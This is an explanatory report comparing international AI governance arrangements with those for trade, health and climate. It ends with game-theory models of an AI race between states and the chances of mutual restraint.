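Tharman wants an equivalent of the IPCC for AI. The IPCC assesses published studies and does no research of its own. Governments agree on the outline of a report and nominate experts, and the panel's elected scientists choose the authors, who work unpaid. The authors state their level of confidence in each main finding. Other experts comment on the first draft, experts and governments comment on the second, and the authors must answer every comment. For the 2021 volume on physical science, 234 authors drew on more than 14,000 papers and responded to about 78,000 comments.

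At the end, government delegates must agree on every sentence of the summary, while the scientists make sure that the wording stays true to the evidence. This gives the summary unusual authority, because governments cannot easily disown findings their own delegates approved. The process is also slow and lets reluctant governments soften sentences they dislike. The last full cycle ran from 2015 to 2023, and through 2024 and 2025 governments repeatedly failed to agree on when the next cycle's main reports should appear.

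The UN climate convention of 1992 set the general aim of preventing dangerous interference with the climate and created yearly conferences to work out the rest. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave rich countries binding targets. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30%. Canada was heading for a large shortfall and withdrew in 2011. The United States never ratified the protocol. Negotiators concluded that countries would leave, or stay out of, an agreement that punished them.

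The Paris Agreement of 2015 therefore lets each country choose its own target but makes the procedure binding. Every five years a country must submit a new pledge, which should be more ambitious than the last. Every two years it reports its emissions and progress, and technical experts review the report, though they are not allowed to judge whether the pledge is adequate. Also every five years, all the parties assess how close their combined pledges come to meeting the common goal of holding warming well below 2°C and trying for 1.5°C. They first did so in 2023. A committee follows up when a country fails to report, but the agreement requires the committee to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive".

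The Paris Agreement relies on publicity and mutual pressure, with modest results. When governments signed it, the UN Environment Programme expected warming of 3 to 3.5°C this century under existing policies. By 2025 its estimate was 2.8°C, or 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries carried out their pledges in full. Part of the improvement comes from cheap solar panels and batteries, which are only partly the result of climate policy. Emissions still reached a record 57.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2024, and 13 of the 195 parties submitted new pledges by the February 2025 deadline.

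Climate has the largest financial promises of the three fields. In 2009 rich countries said they would raise $100 billion a year for poorer ones by 2020. By the OECD's count, they raised $83 billion in 2020 and passed the target in 2022, with loans making up much of the total. In 2024 they promised at least $300 billion a year by 2035, though developing countries had asked for more than $1 trillion. An emergency fund to help countries with climate damage had attracted less than $1 billion in pledges by 2025.

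American membership of climate agreements and bodies has depended on who is president. The United States left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again on 27 January 2026. That month President Trump also ordered withdrawal from the climate convention itself and from the IPCC, and his administration left the Green Climate Fund, the main UN-backed fund for projects in poorer countries. Withdrawal from the convention takes effect a year after formal notice. Chatham House, the London think tank, counts the US departures from the WHO and the climate accords among the reasons international institutions are now poorly placed to take on AI.

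### Well equipped and still failing

Tharman's comparison is right about the rules and institutions each field has. A government that discovers a strange new virus knows whom to call, how soon, and what happens next. No binding global rule settles any of this for a dangerous AI incident, which is why 20 countries were still asking for shared incident reporting in September 2026. The gap is smallest in shared evidence, where the new UN Scientific Panel is AI's counterpart to the IPCC, and widest in dispute settlement and finance.

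But institutions and plans are a poor guide to results. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index, compiled by American and British research groups, scored 195 countries on their readiness for an epidemic. The United States came first and Britain second. Both then had more COVID-19 deaths per head than many countries ranked far below them, because the index measured laboratories and plans but not whether leaders would use them. International bodies also depend on governments to act. The WHO raised the alarm, but it could not make governments spend February 2020 preparing.

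Defenders of these institutions can reply that they should be compared with a world that lacks them. Without the WHO, some countries might have learned of the virus weeks later, and without the Paris Agreement, emissions might be even higher. This is probably true but hard to prove. The same difficulty applies to AI, since nobody knows what a working regime would have prevented.

Some proposals for AI governance recommend existing institutions as models without considering how well they work in practice. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by a mainly Chinese group of experts with a co-leader from Cambridge, recommends the IPCC, the WTO and the health regulations. It credits the WTO with "binding arbitration" and suggests that AI governance could learn from it how to make dispute resolution enforceable. By then the WTO's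 appeals court had been empty for nearly five years. The WTO's founders had made it almost impossible for a losing country to block a ruling, but they required consensus to appoint judges, so one member could stop the whole procedure without breaking up the organisation. An AI framework that copies this design should first change the appointment rule.

### Is age an excuse?

AI diplomacy is young, and most of the work on general-purpose AI dates from 2023 or later. It took 47 years to get from the GATT to a court of appeal for trade, and 41 years to get from the first health conference to the first health convention. The climate convention came only four years after the IPCC was founded, but the Paris Agreement took another 23. Three years after the IPCC's founding, climate cooperation had produced one scientific assessment and no treaty, which is roughly where AI stands now. Tharman's remark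 would therefore be unfair as a criticism of diplomats for being slow.

The field's youth explains why AI governance has so few institutions, but the shortage is still dangerous because a disaster could happen before they mature. The older fields also had time that AI may not have. An IPCC report can take seven years because the physics of carbon dioxide does not change in the meantime, whereas a seven-year assessment of AI would describe systems that nobody uses any more.

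The record is also discouraging because major advances in health cooperation followed crises. The revision of the health regulations dragged on for eight years until SARS sped it up, and the Pandemic Agreement followed COVID-19. Chatham House argues that durable AI governance may likewise emerge only in response to a crisis. Climate is a partial exception. Governments set up the IPCC and signed the convention in response to scientific warnings, before most people had noticed any harm. But they agreed to study the problem and meet again, and put off the harder decisions. Advance warning may be enough to create institutions for evidence and reporting, even where it cannot produce strict limits.

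AI governance could copy the reporting, advisory and review arrangements of health, trade and climate cooperation soonest. The reporting duty in the health regulations requires a contact point in every capital, a short list of questions and a deadline. A version for AI could ask whether an incident was serious, whether it was unexpected, and whether the same system runs in other countries. Companies would have to report to their governments first, because companies hold most of the information about AI incidents. The WTO's notifications would also be easy to imitate. Each government would publish its new AI rules and answer questions about them in committee. It would be just as easy to set up a small centre that provides experts to countries that have none, like the one that provides lawyers to poorer WTO members. From the IPCC, AI governance could take the open review of drafts and the stated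 levels of confidence, but leave out the line-by-line approval that slows its summaries.

Enforcement would take much longer, and the trade model may not transfer at all. When WTO retaliation works, it is because every member can restrict market access in return. If one country shuts out another's steel, the other can shut out its wine. AI safety promises can't be enforced in kind. If a state lets a company release a dangerous model, its neighbours gain nothing by releasing one of their own, so they would have to threaten something else, such as cutting off access to their markets or to chips. Climate negotiators faced the same difficulty, because no country can punish another's emissions by emitting more, and they gave up on penalties after Kyoto.

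## Which international arrangements for AI exist, and what can each of them do?

In 2024 most countries had no part in the main international AI initiatives outside the UN. That September the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a group of 39 experts chosen by the secretary-general, published a count of the countries in seven of these initiatives, including the OECD's AI principles and the declarations of the first two AI summits. The G7 countries belonged to all seven, while 118 countries, mostly developing ones, belonged to none. The experts left out the UN's own work, including the ethics recommendation that every UNESCO member had adopted.

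A recount today would give a very different figure, because the General Assembly has created a forum on AI for all 193 UN members and China has founded an organisation that any state may join. Neither body has produced binding rules. The binding rules that exist come from Europe, and most international work on frontier AI is voluntary.

### Two forums open to every state

UN members adopted General Assembly resolution 79/325 by consensus in August 2025, setting up the UN Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In the Dialogue, governments, companies and researchers discuss cooperation and compare what they have learned, according to the UN's own page, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The Dialogue has a secretariat, but it cannot make rules, inspect companies or judge disputes. The resolution also limits it to non-military AI, so it does not cover AI-driven nuclear war,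 one of the worst risks Tharman named at Davos.

The first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!. The two chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September, which is their own account and commits no government to anything. The second meeting will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its chairs will have a harder job, because they are supposed to work towards common understandings on what international governance should address first, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026).

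The Dialogue's main achievement so far is its attendance. The scholars read the statements that governments made in Geneva and found no shared starting point. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to rest on human rights law, while the Group of 77 and China (the main bloc of developing countries at the UN), Türkiye and Japan did not mention human rights. That omission is weak evidence of opposition, since Japan has signed a treaty on AI and human rights. Governments also said little about where states should deal with AI as a threat to peace. The scholars thought wider access to AI was the subject most likely to lead to real commitments, and the Center on International Cooperation identifies child protection as another recurring theme.

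Nine days after the Geneva meeting, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. Eight more signed at the end of July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). WAICO had 38 founding members by then, and China was the first to approve the agreement, but the organization was still not fully operational (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026).

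SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists the 37 countries that had signed by August. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Vietnam. No G7 or EU member had signed, and neither had India. Several signatories, such as Laos, Zambia and Cuba, belonged to none of the seven initiatives in 2024. A Chinese government-linked centre estimates that the 37 countries have nearly half the world's people, but the share is closer to 40% based on population figures, and China alone accounts for more than two-fifths of that.

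WAICO will have a council that takes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. The council may admit observers and create working groups. According to SESEC, the organisation has three priorities:

- helping developing countries to use AI, through training, joint research and exchanges on policy;
- matching countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, and encouraging open-source projects;
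- supporting the UN's work on AI and development.

*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) gives WAICO's purpose as steering AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", but nearly all of WAICO's planned work is about making AI beneficial and fair. None of it involves limiting or inspecting what anyone builds.

In a June 2026 draft of *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, written before the WAICO agreement was signed, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compared 15 AI arrangements. They gave each a point for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. WAICO got one point out of five, the joint lowest score. The agreement has since given it a list of members and, on paper, a council and a secretariat, but SESEC reported that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance. If it is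 funded mainly with Chinese money, it will find it hard to persuade others that it is independent.

Guey and colleagues also scored what each arrangement emphasises, adding up its attention to sovereignty, development and openness and subtracting its attention to rights and safety. The EU's AI Act scored −2, the UN bodies 0 and WAICO +2. Six of the eight Western-led arrangements got no points for trying to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, which helps explain WAICO's appeal. The contrast in practice may be smaller than the difference in scores, though. Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, picked their 15 cases to represent each camp, and they scored WAICO from a founding statement but several of its rivals from negotiated law.

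The two forums overlap more than they compete at present. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Guterres attended the launch in Shanghai and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi Jinping had announced in 2023. The United States is outside WAICO and sceptical of regulation in general. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), summarising a Reuters report, says that the United States argued at the Geneva meeting that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open-source models as a public good.

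### Binding rules from Europe

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Once it takes effect, the convention will be the first international treaty on AI with legal force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories: 15 members of the Council of Europe, the EU, and five non-member countries (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay). Georgia is the only one of WAICO's first 37 signatories that has also signed the convention.

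By late October 2026 only the EU had ratified the convention. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so at least three of the remaining four must come from signatories that are, such as Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The convention then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, so a fifth ratification in December 2026 would bring it into force on 1 April 2027. The two years since the signing are not unusually long for a treaty, but AI has changed a great deal in that time.

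The AI convention that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature requires states to have measures to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess the risks of AI systems, give people whose rights a system violates a way to complain, and seek to ensure that people know when they are dealing with a machine. Each state must also consider whether some uses need a ban or a moratorium, but the convention itself forbids none.

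It also has three large exemptions. It does not cover national defence. States need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although these must still respect international law. It also does not cover research on systems that nobody can use yet, unless testing them could interfere with people's rights. The convention would therefore do little about an AI model with dangerous capabilities before its release. However, governments must, "as appropriate", exchange information about significant risks, including those that arise in research.

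Private companies are also a partial exception. A state must apply the convention to its own authorities, but for companies it may either apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures". Norway and the EU chose the first option, and Ukraine chose the second.

Enforcement depends on reports and meetings. Each state must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining, and at intervals after that. The conference can make recommendations and help settle disputes amicably, but it has no inspectors or judges and cannot impose penalties. Like the Paris Agreement, the treaty relies on publicity, but it has no numerical goal for measuring progress. The Council of Europe provides the secretariat, and parties from outside the organisation contribute to the cost.

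The convention will change little for companies in the EU. The EU has declared that it will apply the convention to private firms mainly through its AI Act, which became law in 2024 and is much more specific. The Act applies to any company that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and also when people in the EU use a system's output.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission can demand information, evaluate models and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No other international arrangement for AI has comparable powers over these developers.

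The Act takes effect in stages:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses, such as social scoring |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine those developers |
| December 2027 | Most rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit decisions |
| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices |

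The last two dates, for the high-risk rules, were originally August 2026 and August 2027. EU legislators agreed in 2026 to delay them, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. The delay also weakens the convention, since the EU is relying on the Act to fulfil it.

The Act's effect abroad depends on whether companies find it cheaper to maintain one version of a model than two. If they do, a safety test done to meet EU rules also protects users in Nairobi. The literature review *International AI Institutions* treats this kind of spillover, often called the "Brussels effect", as an alternative to building international bodies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which explains how to comply with the rules for general-purpose models, but Meta refused. Companies can also withhold models from Europe, as Meta did with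 some of its models in 2024, blaming unpredictable regulation. Countries outside the EU, including poorer ones, may get safer models because of the Act but have no vote on what counts as safe. The Act also does not cover military AI.

### Voluntary work on frontier AI

The other arrangements deal with frontier AI more directly than the two open forums, but they depend on voluntary cooperation. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced 11 guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Since February 2025, the OECD has run a reporting scheme for the code. A company fills in a questionnaire on how it identifies risks, tests its models and protects them, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

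The scheme makes it easier to compare companies' practices, and a published answer can embarrass a company that later does something else. But the OECD does not check whether the answers are true, and a company that ignores the questionnaire faces no penalty. The scheme also covers only companies, not what governments do with AI.

The OECD has had more influence through its definition of an AI system, which covers machines that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The Council of Europe's negotiators adopted that definition almost word for word, and the EU's is very close to it. Countries that define AI differently cannot easily recognise each other's tests or compare incidents, so the OECD's definition may outlast many declarations.

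The AI summits began as an attempt to get heads of government to take the dangers of frontier AI seriously. At Bletchley Park in Britain, in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration acknowledging that such systems could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In Seoul six months later, 16 companies promised to publish the risk levels they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. Most have since published some kind of framework, but each company sets its own thresholds and can change them.

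After Seoul, the summits included more countries and covered more topics. The Paris summit of February 2025 gave more attention to investment and access, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its declaration. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, but it was voluntary and dealt mostly with spreading AI's benefits. Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

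This shift has helped countries that Bletchley left out, but it has drawn attention away from the worst risks. The summits have no permanent staff or budget. Each host pays for its own summit and chooses the theme, so nobody is responsible for checking whether governments and companies kept the promises they made at the last one.

The most technical of the voluntary arrangements is a network of government institutes that test AI models. It started in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes, which are now the AI Security Institute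 and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The network's members run joint tests to check whether laboratories in different countries get the same result from the same model. If two governments' tests give different results, they cannot agree that a model is too dangerous to release. In 2025, for example, members tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, in several languages for leaks of sensitive data, fraud and cybersecurity weaknesses. The network announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content at its launch, but members fund their own institutes and the network has no authority over them.

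Most of the institutes also lack the power to demand access to a model. They test what companies choose to show them, and can advise but not forbid. The EU is the exception, because of the AI Act. China, which has the best open-weight models (models anyone can download and run), is not a member of the network. Guey and colleagues score formal structure out of five, giving the network three, the summits two and the Council of Europe convention four. These scores reward formal documents over practical work. The convention ranks above the network even though the network has run several rounds of tests and the convention, which the study counts as operating, is not yet in force.

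### AI beside trade, health and climate

*International AI Institutions* sorts proposals for new AI bodies into seven types, including bodies that build scientific consensus, build political consensus, enforce restrictions, respond to emergencies and distribute benefits. Governments have put most of their effort into the two consensus-building types, which are the easiest to set up and require governments to give up the least control. Climate cooperation also began with consensus-building.

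The table below compares the four fields on the six functions. Each entry shows, in order, whether a body or procedure exists, whether it legally binds states, and whether it works. The last is a judgement based on the field's record. WTO dispute settlement, for instance, gets "partly" because it still lacks a working appeals court.

A cell is empty if nobody performs the function for a broad group of countries. AI has four empty cells, though three have some activity. For checking, companies answer the OECD's questionnaire and institutes test some models, but outside the EU nobody can require either, and no body checks what states do. For warning, the United States and China have announced a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in September 2026, but it covers only those two countries. For finance, WAICO has promised training, and the UN secretary-general has put options for voluntary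 funding before the General Assembly, as the World Internet Conference notes. Dispute settlement has the least activity, since even the Council of Europe convention, once in force, will offer only help towards a friendly settlement.

The rules cell is the hardest to fill in fairly. The convention is the only treaty in it, and the AI Act is the law of one bloc, although it binds companies from all over the world.

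| Function | Trade | Health | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared evidence | WTO notifications: yes / yes / partly | WHO data and expert advice: yes / partly / yes | IPCC: yes / no / yes | UN Scientific Panel: yes / no / too early to tell |
| Agreed rules | WTO agreements: yes / yes / partly | International Health Regulations: yes / yes / partly | Paris Agreement: yes / procedure only / partly | Council of Europe convention: yes / not yet in force / too early to tell |
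| Checking of compliance | WTO committees: yes / yes / partly | Self-grading, visits by invitation: yes / partly / partly | Expert review of national reports: yes / yes / partly | **Empty** (voluntary reports and tests) |
| Warning and emergency response | Monitoring reports: barely / no / no | WHO alerts and emergency declarations: yes / yes / partly | IPCC's long-range warnings: partly / no / partly | **Empty** (one channel between two countries) |
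| Settling of disputes and enforcement | WTO panels and retaliation: yes / yes / partly | Arbitration if both sides accept: yes / no / no | Non-punitive committee: yes / no / barely | **Empty** |
| Finance for poorer members | Legal help and training: yes / no / partly | WHO programmes: yes / partly / partly | Climate funds: yes / partly / partly | **Empty** (promises of training) |

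## Why is international agreement on AI hard to reach?

Six obstacles, rather than a shortage of ideas, explain AI's four empty cells. Natorski (2025) notes in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the literature review *International AI Institutions* had already covered 47 proposals by 2023. Governments have acted on few of them. Negotiators on trade, health and climate faced most of the same obstacles, though often in a milder form.

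### Slow treaties and fast technology

Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, reported in June 2026 that the length of the tasks its models can reliably complete alone had been doubling about every four months (cited in Goldstein, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*). At that pace, tasks would become 64 times as long in two years. After more than two years, the Council of Europe's AI convention has still not taken effect. National governments are slow too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June that even the early policy measures were at least a year out of step with the technology.

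Governments may also change their minds about AI while they negotiate. Leicht's *The Early Death of International AI Governance* gives the EU's AI Act as an example. It began as a technical law on a subject few politicians cared about. Once AI became politically important, ministers and heads of government took over from the advisers who had worked out the early compromises. The new negotiators had little reason to trust those compromises, and the law almost failed. A global treaty would have more parties and probably take longer, so governments could change their minds several times.

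Trade rules were easier to negotiate than AI rules because a tariff ceiling on bicycles means the same thing after thirty years. Health is more like AI because new diseases can appear faster than diplomats can list them, so the 2005 International Health Regulations rely mainly on general questions to decide what countries must report. Fast change is therefore a good reason to keep technical limits out of a treaty, but a weaker reason not to agree on duties to report and consult.

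### A few firms in two countries

A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, do most frontier AI work. Chatham House puts private AI investment in the United States at $110 billion and China's AI investment in 2025 at $98 billion, although the two figures may not measure the same things.

This concentration should make agreement easier in one respect. Roberts and colleagues suggest that a deal between China, the EU and the United States might be enough to reduce the main risks, whereas health cooperation needs nearly every country. But when so few parties matter, any one of them can make the deal ineffective by staying out. After the United States left the Paris Agreement, the other members could still limit warming by cutting their own emissions. An agreement on frontier AI without the United States would not cover most of the developers it was written for. Leicht thinks American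 governments have little to gain from an agreement because they can regulate their own companies at any time.

Companies also know much more about their systems than the officials who would write and enforce the rules. Most regulators have too few experts and computers to evaluate a frontier model themselves. This shortage matters more than the gap in spending. Chatham House compares the $527 billion that industry analysts expected the largest cloud companies to invest in 2026 with the €1 billion that the EU set aside to carry out its AI Act, but this exaggerates the problem, since no food inspectorate spends as much as the food industry.

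Many people inside frontier AI companies want help in slowing down. In July 2026, 1,171 of their employees, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). According to the statement, AI may soon automate AI research, and every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown.

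### Military and commercial value

The talks on autonomous weapons show how hard it is to agree on limits to something that armies want. After 12 years of discussion, states met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty. Halfway through the meeting, 98 states supported one, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for such a treaty. But the conference decides by consensus. Russia first blocked the agenda and then refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left open whether it would be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this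 outcome to both American and Russian opposition.

General-purpose AI is even harder to separate from military power, because the same model can help a factory and an army. Both sides usually gain from trade, even if they quarrel over the shares, but with AI a government may worry more about its rival's gain than about its own. The United States therefore restricts China's access to advanced chips. Roberts and colleagues note that at the Security Council's first meeting on AI, in 2023, a Chinese delegate said these controls undermined the prospects for cooperation.

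A freeze on frontier AI today would preserve an American lead, and China could reasonably see that as its purpose. Nuclear diplomacy began with a similar problem. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from that history. The Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the UN in 1946, would have given an international organisation control of nuclear materials and all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was more successful, partly because by then each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading.

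### Disagreement about the size of the risk

AI researchers disagree about how dangerous AI is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites data from more than 2,700 of them. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe, while the rest thought it less likely. Governments also disagree about which dangers to prioritise. Roberts and colleagues found Britain more concerned with long-term safety and the EU with harms that AI already causes.

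Some governments did not think AI important enough to bargain over. Leicht points to an American plan, since withdrawn, that sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips. He argues that a government that understood the stakes would have fought over its tier, but few seemed to notice. This evidence is now out of date, as the support for Finland's September call shows.

Research on climate treaties shows that uncertainty does the most damage to cooperation when countries don't know where the danger begins. *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes* (Barrett, 2012) analyses countries facing a threshold beyond which the climate turns catastrophic. If they know where the threshold is, and the benefit of avoiding it far exceeds the cost, a treaty can easily keep them below it. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be changes little. But cooperation usually collapses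 if they don't know where the threshold lies, because each country can hope that a little more pollution will do no harm. Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found the same pattern in an experiment with human players, reported in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012).

Nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before people lose control of it, or whether such a point exists. This uncertainty hinders agreement more than uncertainty about how bad the loss of control would be. A study that showed where the danger begins would therefore do more for diplomacy than another warning about its severity.

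### The difficulty of seeing what others do

One obstacle to agreement is that a company can train an AI model without anyone outside noticing. By contrast, exporters discover a new tariff when their goods reach the border, and a hidden outbreak tends to show up in other countries' hospitals. According to Anthropic's report, which Goldstein quotes, training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", and whoever carries on in secret while others pause could take the lead. Hatz lists further differences between AI and nuclear weapons, including the large role of private developers.

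Inspections could help, but checking a limit on AI training might mean letting outsiders see what states most want to hide, such as a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) or its training records. Chatham House thinks China cannot accept this, and Leicht believes it is too politically damaging for both powers. Even a perfect inspection method would not persuade a government that suspects the inspectors of spying.

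### Weakened trust in multilateral bodies

Natorski doubts that rich countries will lead multilateral cooperation as they once did, because many of their citizens associate open markets with lost jobs and have turned against the institutions that promoted those markets.

Roberts and colleagues point to problems inside international institutions, which have more members than they did in 1950 and face more complicated subjects, but have barely changed their procedures. Their work also overlaps. At least four organisations write technical standards for AI, so a company can choose the forum that suits it best. Chatham House also cites budget cuts at the UN and its habit of deciding by consensus, which tends to produce whatever the least willing member will accept.

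Public distrust has probably done less harm to AI diplomacy than rules that let a single country block an agreement. Even with public support and ample funding, a weapons conference would still have failed in November if one member could veto its wording. But distrust makes these rules harder to change, because governments that distrust one another keep their vetoes.

### A race between two states

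A simple game illustrates how these obstacles work together. Two states, A and B, each choose whether to develop AI carefully or to race. The payoffs are invented, and higher is better. A's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 for being careful and 4 for racing. If B races, A gets 1 for being careful and 2 for racing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, although they would each have got 3 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

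These payoffs ignore the possibility of disaster. Let *p* be the probability that racing causes one, and *L* the damage it would do to each state. The expected loss is then *pL*, and both states bear it if either of them races. If the probability is 10% and the damage is 20, *pL* is 2, and the payoffs become:

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

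A state that races against a careful rival now gets 4 − *pL*. If *pL* is greater than 1, this is less than the 3 it gets when both are careful, so neither has a reason to start racing. But mutual racing is stable as well. If B races, A faces the danger anyway, and racing (2 − *pL*) still gives it more than care (1 − *pL*). In this game, called a trust dilemma or assurance game, both states would rather be careful together, yet each will race if it expects the other to.

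A's best choice depends on *pL* and on *q*, the probability it assigns to B being careful. On average, A gets 3*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *pL*) from being careful and *q*(4 − *pL*) + (1 − *q*)(2 − *pL*) from racing. The first exceeds the second by *q* × *pL* − 1, so A should be careful if *q* × *pL* is greater than 1. When *pL* is 2, A must think B more likely than not to be careful. When *pL* is 5, A needs to think the probability is only just over 20%. When *pL* is below 1, A will race even if it is certain that B will be careful.

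Evidence about the danger can therefore make agreement possible where it was hopeless before. Whether the states then reach agreement depends on each being assured that the other won't race. Both states need the evidence, because if A puts *pL* at 2 and B puts it at 0.5, B will race, and A, expecting this, will race too.

Scholars disagree about which version of the game fits AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is a trust dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that governments care more about their lead over a rival than about safety, because defeat seems more immediate to them than losing control of AI. The dispute is about what governments want, so mathematics cannot settle it. If governments think this way, better evidence of danger will have little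 effect unless it also makes the danger seem near.

More detailed models give similar results. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research advances at a slower, steady pace. A disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes more likely as the leading firm gets further ahead of safety research. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is moderate, they may either race or hold back together, as in the second table. When it is high, the only stable outcome is for both to hold back.

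The two-state game cannot produce this last outcome because, under its assumptions, a second racer adds no danger. If the expected loss were instead more than 1 point higher with two racers than with one, a state would do better to stay careful even when its rival raced.

Fudenberg and Koh also study what happens when firms can hide their progress for a time. Restraint becomes harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

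Roussel and colleagues model two states that either pause or race towards superintelligence. When one state is ahead, it may pause because it fears a catastrophe while the other races to catch up, a possibility that an even contest leaves out. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports similar behaviour in a laboratory game, where players who fell behind chose the unsafe option more often, although volunteers are a rough stand-in for governments.

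Roussel and colleagues conclude that self-interest could lead both states to pause if they feared a loss of control enough, and that this is more likely when the winner's advantage is smaller. But they accept that the room for a pause currently looks limited. Two of them also work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

### What the two-state game leaves out

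Companies make many of the decisions that the game assigns to states. A company can lose no more than it is worth, so its expected loss from a disaster is much smaller than its country's. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates three pressures on a developer to race: impatience, disregard for harm to others, and competition for the prize. Governments can reduce the disregard for harm by making companies pay for the harm they cause, but countries would still compete for the prize.

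The more states are involved, the harder it is for each to be confident that all the others will be careful. If one state thinks that each of nine others is 90% likely to be careful, and that they decide independently, it should put the chance that all nine will be careful at only 39%. A small group may therefore be easier to start with, provided it includes the states that can build the most dangerous systems.

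A government may also believe that winning would prevent the disaster, because it expects its own engineers to keep AI under control and its rival's to fail. It would then subtract *pL* only when the rival wins, so racing against a careful rival would be worth 4 again, however large *pL* became. Evidence of danger could even speed up the race, because it would make the rival's victory look worse. Such evidence would encourage restraint only if it showed that *nobody* can yet control such a system.

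The states in the game also choose only once, while real governments can respond to each other for years. Fudenberg and Koh show that the threat of a future race can support restraint now. That threat is the closest AI equivalent to retaliation in trade, but it is a worse way to enforce an agreement because carrying it out brings back the danger the agreement was meant to prevent.

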